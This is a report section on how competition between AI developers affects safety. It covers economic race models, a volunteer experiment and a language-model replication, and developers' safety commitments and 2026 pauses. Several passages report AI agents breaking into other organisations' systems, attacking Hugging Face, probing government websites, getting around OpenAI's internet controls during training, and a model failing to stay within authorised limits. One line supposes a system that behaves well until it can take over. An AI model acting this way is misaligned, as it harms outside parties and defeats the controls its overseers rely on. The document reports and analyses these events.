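More safety work reduces the risk in Gan's model, but developers respond by going faster, which cancels part of the gain. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and developers kept their original speed, the catastrophe probability would fall from 75 percent to 63 percent. But when development is safer, an extra month prevents less harm, so its value falls below the 8.3 percent hurdle and developers speed up. Their research share rises from 50 percent to 61 percent, and the catastrophe probability settles at 66 percent. Across the range of improvements Gan tries, the increase in speed cancels 26 to 34 percent of the benefit.

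The same thing happens if every developer has to use a quarter of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent. The research share rises to 75 percent, leaving nothing for customers, and the probability of catastrophe falls to about 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower that probability to about 4 percent.

These results still support safety research, because developers keep at least two-thirds of the benefit when it becomes more productive. But they suggest that estimates of a safety technique's value will be too high if they assume today's pace.

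The offset also explains Gan's pessimism about audits such as those in the White House Accord. If auditors make developers safer but leave them free to choose their speed, each developer still gains as much from arriving early. This conclusion depends on developers never losing customers or investors over a bad report, as in Gan's model. If auditors published their findings and a damaging report reduced a developer's share of the prize, developers would have more to lose by rushing. Gan acknowledges that his model does not measure how well monitoring works.

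### What one developer can achieve alone

If one of the three developers adopts the common rule's slow pace and the other two choose their own, those two reduce their research share from 50 percent to 35, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 57. That is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would bring. If the first developer slows down less, to a research share of 10 percent, its rivals hardly respond and the probability falls only to 68 percent.

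Gan emphasizes that this reduction is much smaller than a common rule would achieve. But lowering the chance of human disempowerment or extinction by 18 percentage points is an enormous improvement, and one company can hardly be expected to remove the danger that two others create.

With these figures, the slow developer's chance of winning the prize falls from a third to about 1 percent. Under Gan's payoff formula, its expected payoff falls by only about a fifth, because everyone's chance of survival rises from 25 to 43 percent. Each rival's expected payoff roughly doubles, because the rival is more likely both to survive and to win. Restraint would therefore benefit the three developers as a group, but the slow developer would be the only one to lose. Its true loss is probably larger, because under the formula it keeps its whole stake even though it arrives about four years after its rivals,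 and a company with large computing bills might not last that long.

In Gan's model, when one of N equal developers slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is more than N × (N − 2) times each developer's own stake, and speed up if it is less. The baseline has three developers and a prize of three times that stake, which is exactly on the boundary. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from the model of Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues, in which competitors respond to a credible promise of caution by slowing down too. The models therefore differ on how rivals would respond, which matters for one of the main objections to unilateral restraint, and neither result comes from observing real companies.

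A shared promise to go slowly would not hold by itself either, because each developer would gain by breaking it. At the common rule's pace, another month of delay is worth only 0.25 percent to a developer, which would need 8.3 percent to justify waiting.

### Publishing everything

Gan finds one other way to slow developers to the pace of the common rule. If each immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, they would all work from the same knowledge and arrive at the same time, so there would be no contest. Each developer's discoveries would also make its rivals' systems more dangerous, so it would take into account the whole increase in hazard instead of a third of it.

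Real publication falls short of this. A developer that publishes three months late has a three-month head start. It can also keep its best methods secret, and foreign competitors can read whatever it does publish. The model also leaves out people who would use published methods to do harm. A partly open industry could therefore face the dangers of openness while its developers still raced on whatever they kept private.

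### Which assumptions produce the numbers

Gan describes his figures as a scenario, not an estimate. He takes the 18-month period and the 75 percent probability from the AI Futures Project's worked example, whose numbers were judgments. He sets the productivity of safety research by assuming, as in his work on risk ceilings, that a year's pause would reduce the probability to 40 percent. The project gave that figure for its cap on risk, not for a pause.

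He also assumes that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, which makes a month worth 8.3 percent. He calibrates the strength of the contest to match that assumption, so the 8.3 percent cannot be evidence that developers race that fast.

The results also depend on how patient developers are assumed to be. If they discounted the future by 1 percent a month instead of 0.25 percent, impatience and the shared hazard alone would produce a hurdle of 3 percent. The contest would account for only the remaining 5.3 points, and its share of the difference between the racing hurdle and the common rule's hurdle would fall from 94 percent to 72 percent.

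The share of the danger attributed to the contest also depends partly on which cause is removed first. If the contest is removed first, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total reduction under the common rule. If developers first start counting all the hazard they cause, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the total reduction. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that ignores two-thirds of the harm it causes acts as if every benefit of speed, including the chance of the prize, were three times as large.

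The contest matters less when the danger is lower. Gan repeats the exercise assuming a 25 percent probability of catastrophe when developers race. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7 percent, the common rule reduces the probability of catastrophe to about 4 percent, and the contest's average share of the difference falls from 65 to 44 percent. If the probability at full speed is below about 12 percent, impatience and the shared hazard are enough to make developers race at the assumed pace, even without a contest.

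If racing developers would get through the period in less than about 13 months, a research share of one-half is not stable at any strength of contest. If safety research achieved nothing, even the common rule would not slow developers down.

### When restraint can last

Developers in Gan's model choose one speed and keep to it, whereas real developers watch each other and adjust. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh let two firms change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than full speed. A catastrophe can happen only when the more capable firm is above the level that safety research can handle, and the risk stays the same or grows as the firm gets further ahead. A catastrophe permanently ends both firms' profits.

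Racing is the only stable outcome when the hazard is low, and restraint is the only stable outcome when it is high. At intermediate levels, either outcome can be stable, as in the stag hunt between states. Firms with identical technology could therefore end up in a safe industry or a dangerous one, depending on what they expect each other to do.

Restraint slows the firms' profit growth, so whether it benefits them depends on the size of the hazard. Suppose that profits grow by 10 percent a year when both firms race and that safety research advances at half of full speed. If both firms move only as fast as safety research, profits grow by 5 percent a year. If the yearly hazard of catastrophe from racing is constant, restraint is better for both firms only when that hazard exceeds 5 percent. If safety research advanced at 90 percent of full speed, restraint would lower growth by only one percentage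 point, and the threshold would fall to 1 percent.

A firm can gain by pausing even if its rival continues, because the rival then becomes the leader and the danger depends on the rival's choices. If the hazard is high enough, the rival will also want to stop, at least until the other firm or safety research catches up, so endless racing is not stable. Tan reached the opposite conclusion because each competitor in his model expects that if it waits, the other will deploy.

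Faster safety research makes restraint more stable in Fudenberg and Koh's model because firms can grow quickly while staying safe. In Gan's model it makes developers race harder, because no level of development is completely safe and, with better research, waiting an extra month removes less danger. Which effect is larger may depend on whether safety research can make a system of a given capability almost harmless or only somewhat less dangerous.

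In one version of the model, a firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time until it deploys the result, so its rival cannot respond sooner. The longer this lag, the larger the lead a cheating firm can build before its rival finds out, and the harder it is to keep both firms paused. If leading developers are only a few months apart, a six-month lag would let a cheating firm move well ahead, while a two-week lag would give it a much smaller lead.

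This is a stronger reason for embedded evaluators than the public's interest in transparency alone, because evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting what companies have built but not released. It also partly addresses the "too much information" result of 2013. In that model, teams choose their level of safety once, so a team that discovers a close rival can only cut corners. When firms can keep adjusting, each can slow down on condition that the other does, but to do that it must know how far the other has progressed. Publishing test scores could still make matters worse if firms have no way to agree to slow down.

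The model assumes that hidden systems are harmless until they are deployed. The attack on Hugging Face gives reason to doubt this assumption, so a secret race could endanger everyone before anyone knew it had begun.

### Waiting for somebody else to find out

Competition can also make firms too slow. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release a new AI system immediately or test it privately and release it later. Nobody knows at first whether the systems are safe. A release reveals the answer, and a firm can then withdraw an unsafe system. The firm that releases first wins a larger share of the market.

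The two systems may share the same flaws, since developers build them in similar ways. If they do, one firm can learn about its own product by watching what happens to its rival's. In a simplified example, a firm that releases early takes an expected loss of 10, and the release gives each firm information worth 8. The two firms together would gain 6, but the one that released early would lose 2, so each waits for the other to go first.

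Choi and colleagues find that when firms release their systems depends on how likely those systems are to be unsafe. When the probability is low, firms release too early in order to get ahead. When it is intermediate, they hold back too much, hoping to learn from each other. When it is high, no firm releases early, which would also maximise their joint profits. Shared flaws also make a race more likely, because a firm whose system turns out to be safe can expect its rival's to be safe too and wants to reach customers first.

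In some cases, a firm releases early only because it expects its rival to, although both would be content to wait. This fear of missing out makes early release more common than the first-mover advantage alone would. If both firms publicly committed to the same testing period, that could remove the fear, since neither would gain from going first.

The model fits ordinary product failures much better than extinction, because it assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. Frontier developers also show little sign of waiting for each other to go first. The result may be more relevant to cautious users, such as hospitals, which can let others discover a system's faults.

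The same work shows that a firm without competitors chooses the best release date for society when its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. If a system earns its developer $10 billion and gives customers a further $30 billion of value, the developer receives a quarter of the benefit and should pay for a quarter of the harm. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would wait too long to release the system. When firms compete, liability alone does not lead them to choose the best date, because each still wants to be first.

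Tan argues that liability can reduce even the risk of extinction, although no one would survive to sue. A developer cannot know whether a misaligned system will cause a small disaster or extinction, so if it holds back an untested system for fear of paying for a small disaster, it also avoids causing extinction. This argument holds only if both risks have the same cause and show up in the same tests. A system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over might never cause the smaller disasters that developers fear paying for.

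### Common ground and missing data

In all of these models, competitors are less careful when being first is worth more and when a small lead decides who wins. Adding competitors usually increases the risk, with exceptions such as when knowledge is private. In every model that compares coordinating with choosing separately, competitors do at least as well by coordinating.

These models also share assumptions that may not hold. Most treat competitors as equally capable, or at least equally good at safety, and assume that everyone agrees on the danger, though company heads disagree a great deal about it. In Gan's model, the value of waiting a month is proportional to the total hazard, so a developer that believes in only a tenth of the danger sees a tenth of the benefit of waiting. The least worried competitor could then set a fast pace for the whole race. The models also give little weight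 to customers who pay more for a safe product, which would make safety a competitive advantage.

Researchers could measure several of the important numbers. For example, they could estimate how much a head start helps a developer by comparing release dates with changes in customers' spending. Gan's baseline implies that a one-month head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08. If customers usually switch back as soon as a rival catches up, the true figure would be closer to 1, and developers would have less to lose from a delay than they fear.

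How developers divide their computing power is even easier to measure, but only companies have the data. In Gan's model, racing developers use 5 percent of their computing power for safety and 50 percent for capability research, which makes safety about 9 percent of all research. Anthropic's figure for one week in July was about 6 percent. Regular figures from every frontier developer would show whether safety's share falls when a rival gets close, as the models of close races predict, and whether developers speed up after a safety technique improves.

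Anthropic's six-week training delay is a small test of unilateral restraint. If its rivals moved computing power away from capability research during those weeks, that would support the models in which restraint spreads. If they moved computing power into capability research, the prize may be too small, in Gan's terms, for one developer's restraint to encourage restraint in others. A few weeks of data from three or four companies would not be enough to tell, because companies change their plans for many other reasons. A series of announced delays, with records of what each rival did before and after, would be far more informative.

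## Evidence on how competition affects safety investment

The models of racing assume that competitors calculate their best move, which people and companies may not do. Researchers have therefore run the race as a game, first with human players and then with language models. Developers' safety promises since 2023, and what became of them, provide further evidence.

### A race between volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to act as companies racing to develop a technology. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs. In each round, both members of a pair chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the rival did:

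| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Participant chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Participant chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. The company further ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied companies shared the prize. A company that won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which it had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Only this maximum differed between groups.

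In the most dangerous version of the race, with a maximum setback risk of 90 percent, two companies that always choose Safe over nine rounds end with 59 units each. Two that always choose Unsafe expect only about 7 each, because each has a 90 percent chance of losing its 68 units. But a company that chooses Unsafe once, against a rival that never does, wins by half a step with a 10 percent risk of a setback. It expects about 99 units, far more than the 59 it would get by always choosing Safe.

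Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions: that people would choose Safe more often when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people who took bigger gambles in a separate task would choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers later added the 10 percent group. Participants in all three groups often chose Unsafe, and after the first round the differences between groups were too small to distinguish from chance.

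The strongest other pattern the researchers found was that participants tended to match their rivals' choices. Among participants who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The effect of falling behind was less clear. After a round in which a participant and their rival had both chosen Safe, each step by which the participant trailed raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by 27 or 34 percent, depending on whether the analysis accounted for the participant's first choice. Only the higher estimate was statistically significant, and only barely. After a round in which the participant had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, trailing slightly lowered the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe.

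The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weak, but stronger than the evidence that the level of risk mattered. The researchers found these patterns after looking at the data, so a new experiment is needed to confirm them. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against reading them as cause and effect, since each choice depends on everything that happened earlier in the race.

The rules, rather than fear, may explain the behaviour of participants who were behind. Only a company that won or tied could suffer a setback, so a participant who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe and collect the extra 1.4 units at no risk. A real developer in last place, however, could still have a ruinous accident.

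The experiment also cannot show whether people would have been more careful without competition, because every participant had one rival and competed for the same prize. To find out, researchers would have to vary the prize or let some people develop the technology alone.

Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population whose members copy successful strategies. When the maximum risk was 10 percent, the most successful strategy was to choose Unsafe every time. At 60 percent, it was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 percent, to start with Safe and then copy the rival. But the simulation matched the volunteers' behaviour best when its members responded only weakly to payoffs. At that setting, members adopted a strategy that earned 50 units more about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The volunteers' behaviour was evidently noisy, and no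 simple strategy describes it well.

### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models and extended it to up to five players. Before interpreting the models' choices, they asked 41 questions about the game's rules, payoffs and current state to check whether the models understood it.

Models could recall the rules well and still lose track of the race or miscalculate their expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic, or changing the labels for the two choices, could change how they played later, even though the game was the same. A model that chooses Safe may therefore have done so by mistake rather than out of caution.

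Models that chose Unsafe about equally often could respond quite differently to risk, to a rival's moves and to being ahead or behind. Adding competitors had no consistent effect. Such an effect would have been hard to interpret because adding players also changes the payoff for choosing Safe. Under the payoff formula, if everyone chooses Safe, each player earns 1 unit per round in a two-player game but loses 0.2 units in a five-player game.

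Pham and colleagues limit their findings to the models and instructions they tested, and do not treat language models as substitutes for human participants. Their study is mainly a reason for caution about using language models to simulate and forecast an AI race.

### From players to companies

Games like these can show that a mechanism is plausible, but not how strong it is in a company. A developer's board answers to investors, customers and courts, and its mistakes can hurt outsiders, a risk that the experiment with volunteers left out.

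Developers also know less about each other's choices than the volunteers, who saw them after every round. Developers can see when a rival releases a model, but usually not how carefully the rival tested it. If companies match each other as the volunteers did, they will probably match a rival's speed more readily than its caution.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

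This is the clearest case of competition weakening a safety commitment, because the new condition explicitly refers to competitors. When the leading developers are only a few months apart, Anthropic may seldom have a lead it considers significant. In the company's defence, a developer that stops while close rivals continue may achieve little. But the new version also weakens Anthropic's incentive to have its safeguards ready on time, since under the old promise it would have had to stop if they weren't.

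Other clauses let developers lower their safeguards without pausing. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic had included a similar clause in its October 2024 policy, on the grounds that it would then be adding little to the risk.

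That reasoning makes the clauses much easier to defend for misuse than for loss of control. Suppose a rival's careless model brings a 10 percent chance of disaster. If the danger comes from criminals who will use whichever model is available, a second careless model adds little. But if the danger is that a model might escape human control, a second model with the same independent risk raises the chance of disaster from 10 percent to 19 percent.

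OpenAI made its best-known promise in July 2023, when it pledged in *Introducing Superalignment* to dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on aligning superintelligence. Even if OpenAI had kept this promise in full, the pledged amount would have become a smaller share of its computing power as the company added more. If its capacity doubled every year, that amount would be 2.5 percent of the total three years later.

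Both leaders of the research team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

Competition for customers is a natural explanation, because chips that serve ChatGPT users cannot run safety experiments at the same time. But the team may also have lost influence because Sutskever had voted to remove Altman as chief executive six months earlier, and Altman had returned within days.

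Testing time also appears to have shrunk. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Automation speeds up existing tests, but people find some problems only by working with a system for a long time. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

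If testers take two months on average to find a certain flaw, and are equally likely to find it at any moment, they have a 95 percent chance of finding it within six months but only 11 percent within a week. The comparison with GPT-4 may exaggerate the problem, because developers now release smaller updates more often, and an update needs less testing than a new model.

According to CBS News, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that AI that helps build its successors could lead to new models arriving too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. Rivals would therefore not be the only source of pressure on testing time.

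### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

In the summer of 2026, developers repeatedly stopped work on safety grounds, mostly after accidents, even though competition was at least as intense as in earlier years. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic found three such cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Google's breaches happened in May, and it disclosed them in September after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

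After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also postponed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), that run began on 28 August. Six days later, the company started releasing GPT-6 Astra.

A broader pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in training had got around OpenAI's internet controls and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to its own systems' behaviour.

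According to KTVU, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Shelving it probably cost OpenAI more than a short pause in training would have, because the model was almost ready to sell. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 six days before the halt, and thezvi judged in October that Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available and would remain so at least until OpenAI's next release.

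OpenAI therefore held back a product just as a rival was moving ahead, the opposite of what the title of Fernández Domingos and Han's paper would lead readers to expect. But OpenAI may have been protecting itself as well as the public, since a model that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and another attack could have brought lawsuits or stricter laws.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack and published reports on it. The reports are useful independent evidence of what the agents did, but the public still depends mainly on OpenAI's own account of how much training it stopped afterwards.

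### What Anthropic delayed and what it continued

Anthropic also cut back after its models' breaches. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision, which makes the delay better evidence of voluntary restraint than a pause after an accident. However, Anthropic made the decision after the summer's incidents had alarmed the public and politicians.

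Part of the work also served Anthropic's commercial interests. Tech Trenches points out that the October prospectus cited protection against theft as the reason for the delay. Protecting model weights from hackers reduces the danger to the public, but it also keeps Anthropic's most valuable property from competitors. A company that cared only about profit might have done some of the same work.

Other changes may matter more than the six weeks. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. It was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. A hundred people are about 2 percent of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees, but they are probably a much larger share of those who can build frontier models. The company had also set up restricted computing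 clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

Meanwhile, smaller research projects continued. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei acknowledges they will make up for some, but by no means all, of the delay. Anthropic also kept releasing models it had already trained, but held some newer ones back from general release until it could better detect misuse.

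WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* gives more detail on METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier. METR based the estimate, which applies to well-specified tasks, on internal data and staff interviews. Its researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the increase. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, a year at twice the old pace would still produce about 77 percent more progress than the year before.

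The delay had no obvious cost on the stock market, and any loss of revenue will come later. Amodei says the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would be stronger evidence of restraint than the original six weeks, because rivals would have had longer to respond.

Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to build its successors is a smaller sacrifice, and no incident prompted it either. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says the reason for it is that AI may soon be able to build its own successor. At the speeds in the earlier example, where the old model doubles researchers' pace and the new one triples it, the wait would delay progress by less than five days. If the new model instead made researchers 12 times as fast, the delay would be almost 12 days.

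In thezvi's reading, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it would not slow the frontier by itself, beyond admitting embedded evaluators. The delay goes somewhat further than that, and further than the February policy seems to require given Anthropic's short lead. Written commitments have been a poor guide to behaviour, since OpenAI did less than it promised in 2023 and Anthropic later did more than its policy required.

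### Can competition raise standards?

Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but he also expects what he calls a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a responsible developer's practices to win back researchers. He says this effect is strongest when the responsible company leads the field, but admits that leading also speeds up everyone else.

Jan Leike's career supports half of this argument. He joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI in 2024 to continue his work on alignment, so OpenAI did lose a senior researcher by neglecting safety. But OpenAI did not rebuild his team to win such people back. Amodei also asks recruits to tell other companies why they chose Anthropic, and thezvi sees a further problem with this. Applicants may praise a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give its rivals an exaggerated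 idea of how much researchers care about it.

There is less evidence that customers reward safety. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a larger share of corporate AI spending than Anthropic's Claude Fable, although OpenAI had admitted the Hugging Face attack in July. Customers could hardly have switched to a supplier without incidents, though, because Anthropic, Google and Meta had also had them. A better test would be an accident at only one developer.

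Imitation among developers is easier to document. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework three months after Anthropic's 2023 safety policy, and Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024. OpenAI later matched Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators. But governments were also pressing for safety policies at the time, so Anthropic's example doesn't fully explain these changes. Companies may also imitate weaker standards. Six months after Anthropic, OpenAI added a clause that allows weaker safeguards if rivals are careless.

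Developers can also help each other by publishing safety methods. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, Amodei cited constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written set of principles. He also said that Anthropic had delayed the first Claude by about six months because it was unsure how safe the technology was. Other developers did not show the same restraint, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The race had already begun when Anthropic released Claude four months later.

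The practices that have spread most easily, such as publishing a policy or admitting an evaluator, require fairly little sacrifice from developers. They can still be valuable, because legislators find it easier to require something that several companies already do. But nobody has shown that competition makes developers copy measures that require large sacrifices, such as giving up months of a lead. OpenAI responded to Anthropic's latest delay by proposing common standards.

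### Why safety spending is hard to measure

Amodei says Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing risks and informing the public about them. The only available figure on its computing shows that about 6 percent of research computing went to safety in a week the company chose. Both statements could be true, because research computing is only one part of the company's efforts and people disagree about what counts as safety work.

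A developer might use 6 percent of its research computing to study deception, 9 percent to make models follow instructions, and 5 percent to protect them from misuse. It could report that 6 percent or 20 percent of its research computing goes to safety, depending on whether it counts only the deception research or all three. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer, but the developer would do most of that work anyway because customers want a model that obeys them.

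The share of a company's computing power that goes to safety can also fall while the amount grows. If a company's computing power doubles while safety's share drops from 10 percent to 6, the amount that goes to safety rises by a fifth. That amount may still be inadequate if more capable models need much more safety work. Researchers need both the share and the amount to judge whether competition reduces safety investment.

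Headcount is becoming a less useful measure of safety investment as AI agents do more of the research. The number of problems fixed is also a poor measure, because it does not show how serious the problems were or why there were so many. Anthropic's 18,000 security fixes could reflect an excellent search or years of careless programming. Amodei says other companies are finding similar numbers of problems with AI's help.

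Even a perfect measure of safety spending would not show what caused it to change. A leading company might spend more on safety because its lead relieves the pressure to move quickly, or because it is richer. Researchers could help separate these explanations by comparing a developer's safety work in the weeks before and after a rival unexpectedly releases a much better model. OpenAI's "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 would be a good case to study.

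Four kinds of records would make such studies possible:

| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Monthly computing power for safety, capability research and customers, under common definitions | Whether safety loses resources when a rival gets close |
| The dates when testers received a finished model and when the company released it | Whether testing gets shorter after a rival's launch |
| Planned training dates, given to an outside evaluator in advance | Whether a delay is real and how long it lasts |
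| Logs of which models research teams used | Whether a developer kept to its waiting period |

Companies already have most of this information. METR's review of Anthropic shows that outsiders can examine internal records and publish a conclusion without exposing trade secrets. They would need similar access at several companies, because one developer's figures cannot show whether being careful made it fall behind its competitors. The fear that competition reduces safety work would look exaggerated if safety's share stayed steady through a dozen surprise launches, but voluntary promises would deserve much less trust if that share fell each time and did not recover.
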